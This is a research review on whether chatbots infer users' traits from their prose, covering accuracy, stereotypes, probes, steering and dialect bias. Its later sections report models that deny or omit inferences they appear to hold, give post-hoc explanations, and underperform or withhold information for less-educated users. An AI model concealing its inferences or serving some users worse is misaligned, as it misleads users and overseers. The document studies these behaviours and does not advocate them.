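In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could tell Democrats from Republicans. They used arguments by 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party, and up to 100 recent comments from each of about 2,000 Reddit users. There were almost as many Democrats as Republicans, so guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.5.

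From a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, where a "text" was everything a person had written in one forum. Combining several texts helped, especially when the researchers counted only those on which the model was most confident. When they did this with texts outside the politics category, the per-person score rose to 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit. Unlike in the test with the three exam answers, GPT-4o's confidence predicted how well it scored. It scored over 0.8 on the texts it was surest about and about 0.5, no better than chance, on those it was least sure about.

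Some subjects reveal much more about a writer's politics than others. On Debate.org, arguments about religion were almost as revealing as arguments about politics (0.74 against 0.75), followed by science (0.70) and health (0.69). Sports, music, fashion and films revealed less, although mentioning Taylor Swift or Tesla can now be a political clue. The results held with a stricter filter for removing political content from the general texts.

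These conditions were favourable because everyone belonged to one of two camps. The Reddit users were also active partisans, chosen because other members of r/Conservative or r/democrats had approved of their comments. Alizadeh and colleagues included moderates, and political orientation was then the hardest of their four traits to infer. One of the two models chose correctly among the three options less than half the time, and the other did worse on conservatives than on liberals or moderates. In the Indian study, predictions of people's 2024 votes from their ChatGPT histories scored 0.52, with the ruling party, the main opposition and any other party as the options.

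For religion, the same histories gave a score of 0.71. A program that always answered "Hindu" would score the same if the participants matched India's population, which is about 80% Hindu. The participants' YouTube searches gave 0.83, which would beat that baseline.

### Form and topic

Spelling, dialect and the errors language learners make point to a writer's first language or country whatever the subject, but most of the evidence for politics, income and parenthood comes from the topic. For example, a message that mentions the school run suggests that the writer is a parent, almost regardless of how it is worded.

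Topic cues can mislead because people often ask questions on someone else's behalf. A man may ask about the menopause because his wife is going through it, and a teacher may ask about university scholarships for a pupil. When Zaman and Garimella had a model sort personal disclosures into categories, they told it to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. A model that makes the same assumption when profiling users will sometimes describe the wrong person. Form cues avoid this problem but fail in other situations, such as when the user pastes in a colleague's email or has a chatbot polish the message first.

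Few studies separate style from content. The ChatGPT histories still contain all their topics, and Agarwalla and Sayer note that people in financial forums sometimes wrote things like "I'm a single male", so the high scores for sex and country can't be attributed to style. Lee's three exam answers come closer to testing style because everyone answered the same question, and most of the models did badly on them.

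### Inference and stereotype

A cue is evidence about a trait only if people with the trait produce it at a different rate than people without it. Otherwise its likelihood ratio is 1, and a guess based on it is no better than one based on how common the trait is in general.

Panda and colleagues gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked them to infer each writer's sex, race, social class, education and whether they lived in a town or the country. The models could say there was no way to tell, which the researchers regard as the only right answer, but many models still guessed. One reply described the writer of the cruise question as female, because women supposedly like to plan ahead, and also as White, well off, urban and highly educated.

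GPT-4.1 Mini guessed the writer's sex for 210 of the 212 questions, and 157 of those guesses were male. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that read the ChatGPT histories, guessed for 169, of which 105 were male. Its tendency to mistake women for men in those histories may therefore be partly due to a habit of guessing male even when the text contains no clues to the writer's sex. For race, the models that guessed nearly always answered "White". GPT-5 almost always declined to guess, but larger models were not consistently more cautious than smaller ones. Instructing the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient removed nearly all the guesses about sex and race, but many guesses that the writer was highly educated remained.

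The researchers' standard is a little too strict for some of the questions. Asking about cruises is weak evidence of a higher income, and someone who asks how to improve a credit score probably isn't a child. Such clues could justify shifting the odds slightly, but not a firm label or the explanations the models gave. The models treated technical vocabulary and an analytical tone as signs of a male user, and empathy and travel planning as signs of a female one. Several models described their reasoning as speculative or biased but still gave the label.

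A stereotype in this sense is a likelihood ratio that the model has set too high. Men may well ask technical questions somewhat more often than women, so a model that sees one and raises its estimate that the user is male from 50% to 60% could be well calibrated. A model that simply concludes the user is male has treated weak evidence as strong. *DAIQ* measures how readily models do this when asked to infer demographics. Researchers examine a model's internal activations to find out whether it also does this while answering an ordinary question.

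### Rare traits

Even a model with no stereotypes will be wrong about most of the people it singles out if the trait is rare. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in both directions: it detects 80% of the people who have a trait and clears 80% of those who don't. Suppose also that 5% of users have the trait. Out of 1,000 users, 50 have it and the model flags 40 of them. It also flags 20% of the other 950, which is 190 people. The precision is:

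40 / (40 + 190) = 0.174, or about 17%

Five out of six flagged users don't have the trait. The model is right about 80% of users overall, while a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 95%.

With a trait that half of users have, the same model would reach 80% precision, so the precision found in a test with two equal groups, like the one on Democrats and Republicans, doesn't carry over to a small religious minority or an uncommon health condition. At a base rate of 5%, the model would need 95% accuracy in both directions to be right about half the people it flags, and about 99.4% to be right about 90% of them. None of the chat-log results for sex, age, personality or politics comes near that.

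If a developer has the model flag only the clearest cases, precision rises but recall falls. If the threshold is strict enough, the model never predicts the rare group. In the ChatGPT histories, people aged 45 or over made up 5.6% of users, so a model that never predicted that group would have lost very little overall accuracy.

### Whose traits models misread

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations that Llama gave for its guesses and found four recurring assumptions. Llama assumed that people who write about technical topics are men, that technically skilled people are Westerners, that people who write fluent English are American, and that people with contemporary interests are young. Its errors fit these assumptions. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often citing their questions about Linux, software engineering or finance. It assigned younger age brackets to users over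 45 who discussed 3D-modelling software. In 124 cases it named a country outside the four in the study, and 113 of those guesses were the United States or Britain.

The explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers. The model's precision for India implies that it also mistook about 60 people from the other three countries for Indians, and fluent English can't fully explain those errors.

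This kind of error can occur even when a model's assumptions about groups are accurate. Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of male and female users, and 60% of the men and 30% of the women ask about programming. Two thirds of the people who ask about programming are men. A model that always picks the likelier answer, "male", is right about 67% of them but wrong about every woman. More text helps only if it contains cues that point the other way. If the model treats 500 messages about programming as 500 independent pieces of evidence, it will become more confident in the wrong answer, much as LambdaG did with repeated semicolons.

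Average accuracy therefore doesn't show that the errors fall on people who write unlike most of their group, such as the Nigerian engineer with American-sounding English or the 17-year-old who writes formally for a teacher. The same person can also write typically for their group in one setting and atypically in another, so a model might well have guessed the 17-year-old's age correctly from a text message. Lee cites the linguist Jack Grieve's argument that writers differ mainly in register, the way they adjust their language to the situation, rather than in the dialects of the groups they belong to.

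### Checking a guess about a belief

No record can settle what someone believes the way a birth certificate can settle their age, so researchers have to rely on a substitute. Four tests used different substitutes, so their scores measure success at different tasks. The Debate.org test used the party that people had named in their profiles, and the Reddit test used the approval of a partisan forum. Alizadeh and colleagues used where people placed themselves on a scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and counted everyone between the two extremes as moderate. The Indian study asked how people had voted, though some people vote tactically for a party they don't much like.

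Lee, Kim and colleagues checked their Reddit labels by having five people read samples of the comments and guess each user's side. The majority guess matched the label 92% of the time. But the readers were judging from the same kind of evidence as the model, so a user who was playing a part could have fooled both.

Beliefs also change, and the survey behind the X study dates from 2018, years before the models read the accounts. Arithmetic can update an age from 2018 but not a political view, so a guess scored as wrong could have been right about the person's current views, and vice versa.

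Tests of personality inference have similar problems, since they score models against questionnaires in which people describe themselves. Someone who is careless about deadlines may sincerely claim to be conscientious. If a model rates that person as low in conscientiousness, the test counts the rating as an error, although a colleague might agree with it.

The same uncertainty makes it hard for users to correct a wrong guess about their politics. A user can prove their age or gender with a document, but someone whom a chatbot wrongly takes for a conservative can only deny it, and a conservative who hides their politics would deny it too.

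## Do models form a picture of the user without being asked?

In most tests of profiling, researchers ask the model to guess the user's traits, but a student who wants help with random slopes hasn't asked for that. Models sometimes infer things about their users while doing other tasks, and their answers can change when researchers alter the internal values that track a user's traits. How often this happens in everyday chats with the best current models is unknown. The most direct evidence comes from older or smaller open models, and largely from made-up conversations.

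Researchers look for unrequested inferences about the user in what a model writes unprompted, in how its answers change when a clue to the user's identity changes, and in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text.

### Unprompted remarks

The clearest evidence is a reply that mentions something the model has inferred about the user. According to Piper, many academics and industry researchers have reported that a model identified them from a draft or in the middle of a chat. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian also revealed a guess, in this case about the user's first language. If the model had just switched to simpler English, the user would probably not have noticed.

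Cases like these show that models sometimes guess without being asked, but not how often, and a model may guess without saying so. A correct remark may also come from something other than the user's prose. For example, Claude Code passes a logged-in user's email address to the model, which is why the model quoted the account holder's address in the early run by Desai and colleagues. If the model had given only the name, it would have seemed to identify the account holder from writing style.

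Models can recall much more about a user when given a name. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a name and an occupation and asked about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of famous people. When they gave it only an email address, its answers were less certain about who the user was.

The software around a model also affects whether it answers. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 on 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer for 323 through Claude Code but only 14 through the API. Testing through the API may overstate how readily a model names people inside a finished product, but in a test inside the product, the model may get the name from the account.

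### Changes in behaviour

A more systematic approach is to keep the request the same, change a clue about who is asking, and compare the answers. Zhong and colleagues did this with 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented ordinary Americans. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would act that way. In others, it estimated its chance of solving a hard problem or responded to a request that might be harmful.

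On average, the effects were small. The model's confidence in its own choice was 1.4 percentage points lower when the user was a well-known AI figure than when the user was an ordinary person. The invented colleagues produced a smaller shift in the same direction, which suggests that the employer explains some of the effect and the name explains the rest. Celebrities from outside AI had almost no effect on confidence.

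Some individuals produced much larger shifts. When the model was told the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, and the model treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. When it was told the user was the linguist Emily Bender, it treated them as suspicious 14 points more often. Nobody had told the model to take the user into account, so this is good evidence that it used an identity without being asked. It isn't evidence that the model inferred anything from prose, since the researchers supplied the identity.

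Tests that vary the prose have a different problem, because a cue can change an answer without the model inferring anything about the writer. A chatbot may reply casually to a message in dialect simply because the message is casual. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues to the same group changed models' behaviour in different ways, and that dialect differed most from the others. If the models had been responding only to the inferred group, the cues should have changed the answers in roughly the same way. The paper attributes the inconsistency to differences in how strongly the cues trigger demographic inference and to the other linguistic properties each cue carries.

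### How a probe works

To find out what happens between the message and the answer, some researchers examine the activations directly. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as the user's age, from a model's activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for four traits in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that is now long out of date. They worked as follows:

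1. They gathered conversations with users whose traits they knew. They had no suitable collection of real chats, so they had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model write 13,900 conversations between a chatbot and an imaginary user with a given trait.
2. They ran each conversation through Llama and recorded its activations. At each layer, or stage of processing, Llama represents every token as a list of 5,120 numbers. The researchers added the words "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message (or the same words with another trait) and kept the list for the final token.
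3. They gave each of the 5,120 numbers a weight, and adjusted the weights until the weighted sum was high for users in one category, such as adolescents, and low for everyone else.
4. They tested the probe on the fifth of the conversations that they had held back.

In symbols, the probe's estimate is:

P(user is in the category) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

The x values are the activations, the w values are the weights, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. This process changes only these weights, not Llama itself.

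The words added in the second step come close to asking the model for a guess. Chen and colleagues also trained probes at the end of the user's message, with nothing added. These probes were nearly as accurate, and they are better evidence of what the model represents without being asked.

### What the text already gives away

Such scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well the words of the conversation predict the trait by themselves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this by training a classifier on counts of words and character sequences from the same conversations, without using Llama at all. These are the accuracies:

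| Trait | Guessing the commonest category | Probe with added words | Probe without them | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four categories) | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender (two) | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education (three) | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status (three) | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The probes did no better than the word counts, within the margin of error. The prompts had told the writing models to make each conversation reflect the user's trait, so the wording itself gave evidence of it. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes such characters rather than signs of the trait itself.

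Garg proposes measuring how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe uses:

share of headroom = (probe − text alone) / (1 − text alone)

Another study got a convincing result with a probe that predicts whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probe was 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a text classifier with the same training scored 49%. The probe's share of the headroom, the gap between the text classifier's accuracy and 100%, is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%. For the user traits, there is almost no headroom. Garg concludes that Chen and colleagues' accuracies neither establish that the model represents its user nor rule it out.

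The probes' accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But later layers may just arrange the same clues from the text in a form that a weighted sum can use more easily.

Results with real people are weaker. Chen and colleagues had 19 volunteers ask the chatbot for advice on clothes, travel and exercise while a dashboard showed the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings were right 78% of the time on average for age, gender and education. But all 19 volunteers had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a program that called everyone a college-educated woman aged 18 to 64 would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming that neither of the two volunteers outside the 18 to 34 range was over 64.

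*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on conversations by users whose demographics were on record. For Google's Gemma model, the macro F1 scores generally stayed below 0.3, although in the later layers the probes beat simple baselines for most traits. Macro F1 gives small groups as much weight as large ones, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the accuracies above. Even so, they suggest that real users reveal much less about themselves in conversation than invented users whose traits are meant to show.

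### Stereotyped topics

A better test uses probes that were not trained on the clues being tested. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes only on introductions in which users stated the trait, for example by giving their age as 16, and on introductions that revealed nothing, which had their own "no information" category. They then built 14,000 conversations from templates, in which a user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing by friends. Some conversations included details that matched a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian users. They used small open models from Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI.

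After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The probes had not been trained on topics such as miso soup, so the link between the topics and the group must have come from the models.

Stating a different identity at the start reduced the effect but didn't always remove it. When users introduced themselves as white and then discussed topics associated with another group, Gemma's probe favoured that group over the stated one. Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations that clashed with the stated gender.

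The templates kept the style much the same, so these results concern content. They also leave some doubt about whether the activations describe the user or just the topic of conversation. The researchers added the same words as Chen and colleagues, and after a conversation about miso soup, "Asian" may be a likely way for a model to finish "I think the race of this user is" even if it hasn't already classified the user. The probes were also unreliable for Llama and Gemma, drifting towards "child" during neutral conversations that contained no clue to the user's age.

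Some of the effect did reach the models' answers. After discussing stereotypically Asian topics, one user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and the story included Korean street food and K-pop.

### Altering the activations

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in a model's activations, and the model may not use it. A probe could probably detect the word *cheers* from the activations for the curlew message, but the word need not affect the model's explanation of random slopes. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the encoded value and seeing whether the answer changes.

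Chen and colleagues did this by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in ten of Llama's layers while it wrote its answer:

new activations = old activations + N × (direction of the probe's weights)

For each trait, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question by pushing the model's activations towards opposite values, such as male and female, with N setting the strength of the push. GPT-4 then judged which answer went with which value. When the researchers used the probes trained without the added words to push the activations, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 28 of the 30 questions on gender, 29 on socioeconomic status, and all 30 on age and on education.

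One change affected the information the model gave, not just its tone. When a user asked about transport to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The probes trained with the added words were slightly more accurate at reading all four traits but worse at changing the answers. For gender, they succeeded on 24 of 30 questions. The direction that best predicts a trait may therefore not be the one that most affects what the model writes. This makes a probe's accuracy a poor guide to how much the model uses the information.

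Altering activations shows that a model *can* respond to an internal value, but not how much it does so in an ordinary chat. The change may be much stronger than anything a real message causes, and it may work partly by making certain words more likely. When Neplenbroek and colleagues increased N far enough, the answers were reduced to the name of the group. Pushing the models towards "no information" made their answers to indirect questions, such as the request for a festival story, mention the stereotyped group even more often.

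A mistake by the dashboard hints at what happens when nobody steers the chatbot. The dashboard showed a male volunteer as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses to him, although he hadn't mentioned his gender. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the reading was wrong about the person but matched the chatbot's behaviour. These cases are more informative than correct readings, because a man who gets advice on suits may just be getting the chatbot's usual answer.

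*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) draws out a model's beliefs about the user in a natural conversation, compresses them into a short list of numbers, and trains a system to reconstruct them from the numbers alone. Researchers can then edit the list and put it back into the model. Changing the user's inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same harmful request. Because the method starts by drawing the beliefs out, this is stronger evidence that they affect the model's behaviour than that they form unasked.

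### Denials and silence

Users can't reliably find out what a chatbot has inferred about them by asking it. In the experiment with stereotyped topics, Neplenbroek and colleagues also had users ask direct questions such as "What is my race?" No model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers, even when the probe almost always predicted that group. Declining to answer is reasonable here, since a taste for miso soup is weak evidence of anyone's race, but it doesn't tell the user what the probe shows. Neplenbroek and colleagues also cite work by Anjali Kantharuban and others, who found that models tailor their answers to a user's identity but don't disclose it when asked.

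Models have also identified people whose names they rated as unfamiliar. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the writer of 1.3% to 4.2% of texts by people whose names they had rated 0 for familiarity. This isn't necessarily deception, because the ratings came from separate requests, and a page of prose can lead a model to a name that it doesn't recognise when given the name alone. But a chatbot may be able to identify someone even if it says it doesn't know them.

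A model's written reasoning may also omit the user. Zhong and colleagues told 24 models that the user was Askell, and 22 reported less confidence in their own choices than with an ordinary user. Among older models, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned it less than 3% of the time, though Gemini 3.5 Flash still did so 63% of the time.

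For Claude Sonnet, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave things out. A second experiment avoided this problem by switching reasoning off. Well-known AI figures still lowered Sonnet 5's confidence by 1.1 to 1.3 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 points with reasoning on, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the model reasoning about the user in words.

### Explanations that are true but not the cause

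When a model explains why it guessed a name, the explanation may have little to do with how it arrived at the guess. Piper concluded, with good reason, that the explanations she received were made up afterwards. ChatGPT wrote that her college application essay was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas for a living. The essay is about a school debating contest, so ChatGPT seems to have started from her name and worked backwards to a reason.

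Desai and colleagues, on the other hand, found that outside evidence supported 95.9% of 5,414 checkable claims in explanations that four models wrote for 2,000 conference reviews. The checker, Gemini 4 Argon with access to Google Search, was also one of the four models being examined, so the check was not fully independent.

Both findings can be right, because a claim can be true without having caused the guess. Suppose a model attributes the curlew message to a particular student and explains that this student works on wading birds and uses British spelling. A web search might confirm both facts. But if the model gives the same name after someone changes *analysed* to *analyzed* and *colour* to *color*, the spelling did not affect the guess. Researchers have to change the text and run the model again to find out what caused a guess.

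Desai and colleagues tested whether dates in a text affected models' verdicts on whether a person or an AI had written it. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than today's language models. The researchers took 190 documents containing dates and changed every year to 2026. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on who wrote the prose, and at most four on who had the ideas. Running the same prompt twice produced as much variation. The dates were real, but they hardly affected these models' verdicts. They had more effect on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which changed 30 of its verdicts on who had the ideas.

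An explanation can still contribute to an answer if the model writes it first, because each new word depends on the words before it. When Desai and colleagues prompted GPT-6.1 Sol to write observations before its verdict, it became over 10 percentage points more accurate at recognising human ideas in AI-written prose. Piper's objection applies most clearly to reasons a model gives after naming someone.

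## Do answers get worse for some groups of users?

Models answer some groups of users differently, but the average differences are small in tests with real chat histories. Larger differences appear when a message states who the user is, or when it is written in a stigmatised dialect or weak English. With dialect or weak English, the model may be reacting to the wording without inferring anything about the writer. Most of the evidence comes from open models much weaker than today's best.

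### A matched-pair test

In a matched-pair test, researchers ask a model the same question in two wordings that differ only in a cue to the user's identity, and compare the answers. Here is an invented pair, based on a salary question by Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*:

> I have a job offer as a software engineer in Seattle. I have a degree in computer science and have freelanced for three years. What starting salary should I ask for?

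> I am having job offer as software engineer in Seattle. I have degree in computer science and I am freelancing since three years. What starting salary I should ask?

The job, degree and experience are the same, so the two answers should match. If the second figure is consistently lower, the wording has cost the writer money.

However, the wordings may differ slightly in meaning. The second writer is clearly still freelancing, while the first may have stopped. Published tests have the same problem. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* includes a medical question in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak. "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" became "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". An AAVE speaker reviewed the translations, but *done* usually marks a completed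 event in AAVE, so a model might treat the weight loss as over.

Models also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. Suppose the salary figures for each wording have a standard deviation of $5,000, and the averages over 20 runs differ by $2,000. The standard error of that difference is:

5,000 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = $1,581

The gap is 1.3 standard errors, and chance often produces a gap that large. With 200 runs per wording, the standard error would be $500, and chance would almost never produce a gap of $2,000.

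Even a reliable gap between groups doesn't show that the user's identity matters, because almost any rewording can change a model's answer. Researchers therefore need to compare the gap with the changes that neutral rewordings produce. They also need to test many questions, because a gap in answers about one job offer may not appear in answers about another.

### The same question after different people's chats

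Kearney and colleagues asked models the same questions after different conversations. They took 8,011 real conversations from PRISM, a collection in which 1,396 people talked to 21 chatbots and reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. They put each conversation before each test question, as if the same user had asked it next. Two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, answered each question with yes or no, or with a salary. For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the probability of each answer, which avoids random variation between runs.

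The right answers didn't depend on the user's demographics, and a doctor checked this for the medical questions. In some fields, over half the questions got significantly different answers for Black and White users, or for women and men. At the threshold the researchers used, chance alone would produce about 5%. These are the main patterns across all the questions in each field:

| Field | Questions | Main differences |
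|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 102 | Both models tended to recommend seeking care more often to non-White users than to White users, but less often to users of mixed ethnicity and older users. Qwen3 recommended it less often to non-binary users than to men. |
| Law | 100 | Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users favourable answers more often than men. Qwen3 gave them more often to Black users, and less often to users of mixed ethnicity, than to White users. |
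| Government benefits | 100 | Both models told women and non-binary users less often than men that they were eligible. |
| Politics | 132 | Both models gave more liberal answers to women, non-binary and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones to Black and older users. |
| Salaries | 100 | Both models recommended less to non-White and older users. Llama 3 recommended more to women than to men, and Qwen3 more to non-binary users than to men. |

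The largest average salary difference was just over $400, or 0.4% of a $100,000 salary. Effects in medicine and law may be larger than usual, because the researchers chose versions of the questions that left each model most uncertain.

Kearney and colleagues found that answers differed between groups, but they compared them for consistency rather than correctness, so their results don't show that any group got worse answers. For example, it isn't clear that telling someone with a two-day headache to see a doctor is better than not doing so. The two models also tended to lean in opposite directions on legal questions, so a group that did badly with one could do well with the other.

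The study doesn't isolate writing style either, because the conversations also differed in topic and some users may have mentioned who they were. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, and the researchers did not try to separate the effects of ethnicity and birthplace, so the results for Black users may not apply to African Americans.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* repeated most of this test in 2026 with three other open models, the newest of which was Qwen3.6 27B, and added 26,521 conversations from a second collection. Many differences between groups were again statistically significant but very small. Where salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other fields, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50.

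Individual conversations mattered far more. Salary recommendations could differ by up to $20,000 from one conversation to another, mostly depending on what the user had talked about. Conversations about luxury travel raised the figure, while those about budgets or job hunting lowered it. The study compared pairs of users to separate the effects of topic and group. These are the average differences between the salaries that Google's Gemma recommended to the two users in a pair:

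| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

A different topic added about $180, while a different group added $3 to $14.

The topics a group discusses can disadvantage it even if the model infers nothing about its members. Younger people in PRISM talked more about job hunting, which lowers salary recommendations, and they got slightly lower recommendations. But topic seems to explain only part of the differences between groups, because adding it to the statistical analysis reduced the influence of demographic traits by about 14%.

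The study also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer seven traits from the PRISM conversations. On only two traits, gender and English proficiency, the model did better than always guessing the most common category. Most of the differences between users therefore probably don't come from accurate guesses about who they are.

### Names, stated traits and chat histories

The best-known evidence of equal treatment is OpenAI's 2024 study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, which changed the user's name and found no difference in the overall quality of ChatGPT's answers between names suggesting different sexes or ethnic groups. When the name did change an answer, under 1% of the changes reflected a harmful stereotype. OpenAI was testing its own product and used a language model to compare the answers, but independent studies have also found that names have little effect.

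*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini, on 1,666 questions and writing tasks, with three runs per prompt. The tasks included questions in Kearney and colleagues' five fields, medical claims to check, and disputes in which the model had to decide whether the user was at fault. The researchers conveyed the user's age, gender or ethnicity in six ways and looked for significant differences in 24 combinations of task and trait.

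Names in the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before a conversation, produced significant differences in only one of the 24 combinations. Real chat histories produced them in nine, and messages in which the user stated the trait produced them in 20.

Even the direction of the difference between groups can depend on whether users state a trait or the model infers it from their chats. When users stated their age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older people and advised them to seek medical care over 10 percentage points more often. In Kearney and colleagues' test with real chats, the models recommended lower salaries to older users and were less likely to advise them to see a doctor. A model may assume that a user who mentions being 60 wants an answer for a 60-year-old, which can be reasonable, but an older person's chat history contains no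 such request.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* found the same problem with race in GPT-5.2 and two small open models, which it tested on health, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and field, at least two cues produced reliable differences in opposite directions. Names usually had almost no effect. Dialect had an effect more often, but its results disagreed with those of most of the other cues in six of the nine combinations.

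These results limit what we can conclude from OpenAI's findings. Changing a user's name doesn't change their prose, so equal treatment of *Emily* and *Lakisha* doesn't show how a chatbot treats a message written in dialect or in a learner's English.

### Dialect, jobs and criminal judgments

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published the best-known test of dialect in *Nature*. They gave models tweets in African American Vernacular English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, then measured the probability the models assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the writer. The method adapts the *matched guise*, an experiment from the 1960s in which listeners judge recordings in two dialects or languages without knowing that the speaker is the same person.

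*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that most of the models linked African American Vernacular English to traits more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that researchers had recorded among people since the 1930s. When the prompt named the writer's race, the same models gave much more favourable descriptions. Larger models were no better, and training on human feedback widened the gap between models' associations with the dialect and their associations with the race.

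Hofmann and colleagues also had models match writers to occupations and judge hypothetical criminal defendants from their tweets. The models matched AAVE speakers to less prestigious jobs, and convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. These models are now several generations old, and courts don't use chatbots to sentence defendants from their tweets. The results are most relevant to software that ranks job applicants or tenants by what they have written.

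Later models still show the bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 pairs of tweets with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The researchers took the most common of five answers to reduce random variation, and measured the gap as:

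d = average difference between the paired ratings / standard deviation of those differences

All three models rated the Standard English versions of the tweets higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. When the models saw one tweet at a time, most of the effects were small or medium (by convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). The gap was widest for how articulate the tweet was (0.59 to 0.69) and close to zero for determination.

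The bias grew when the models rated both versions side by side, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to compare two cover letters may therefore get more biased ratings than a test on single letters would predict. In this setting, naming the dialect generally increased the bias further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming the writer's race made models more favourable.

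Part of the gap may come from formality. The AAVE tweets are casual posts, and the Standard English versions are translations by paid workers, who may have tidied them up. A model that rates slang as less sophisticated would also rate a White teenager's posts lower. But Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against any departure from Standard American English could adequately explain the stereotypes.

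Abdullah and Orji tried to separate the effect of race from that of a dialect's prestige. They wrote prompts about a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, using 260 sentences in four varieties of English, and measured which adjectives ten open models favoured. All ten linked African American Vernacular English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Pidgin did worst overall. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, did better than Standard American English when the writer was a possible tenant, but worse as the relationship became more personal.

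Both Nigerian varieties point to the same nationality, so a model that reacted only to nationality or race should treat them alike. The result suggests that models also learn people's attitudes about how respectable a dialect is. Because a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, they may exaggerate the features that models associate with each variety, although two native speakers checked them.

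All these studies measure what a model associates with a writer, and those associations may have little effect on the help the writer gets. For example, a chatbot may rate a message as inarticulate and still explain random slopes well to the person who wrote it.

### Wrong answers and refusals

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, measured how accurately GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions when a short user biography came before the question. The biographies varied in the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

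All three models were less accurate for users with less education or weaker English, and the drop was largest for those with both. Foreign users with more education fared much better. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. The questions have known answers, so lower accuracy is clearer evidence of worse service than a difference in salary advice. But the models had a description of each user, and few people describe themselves to a chatbot that way. The models are also more than two years old.

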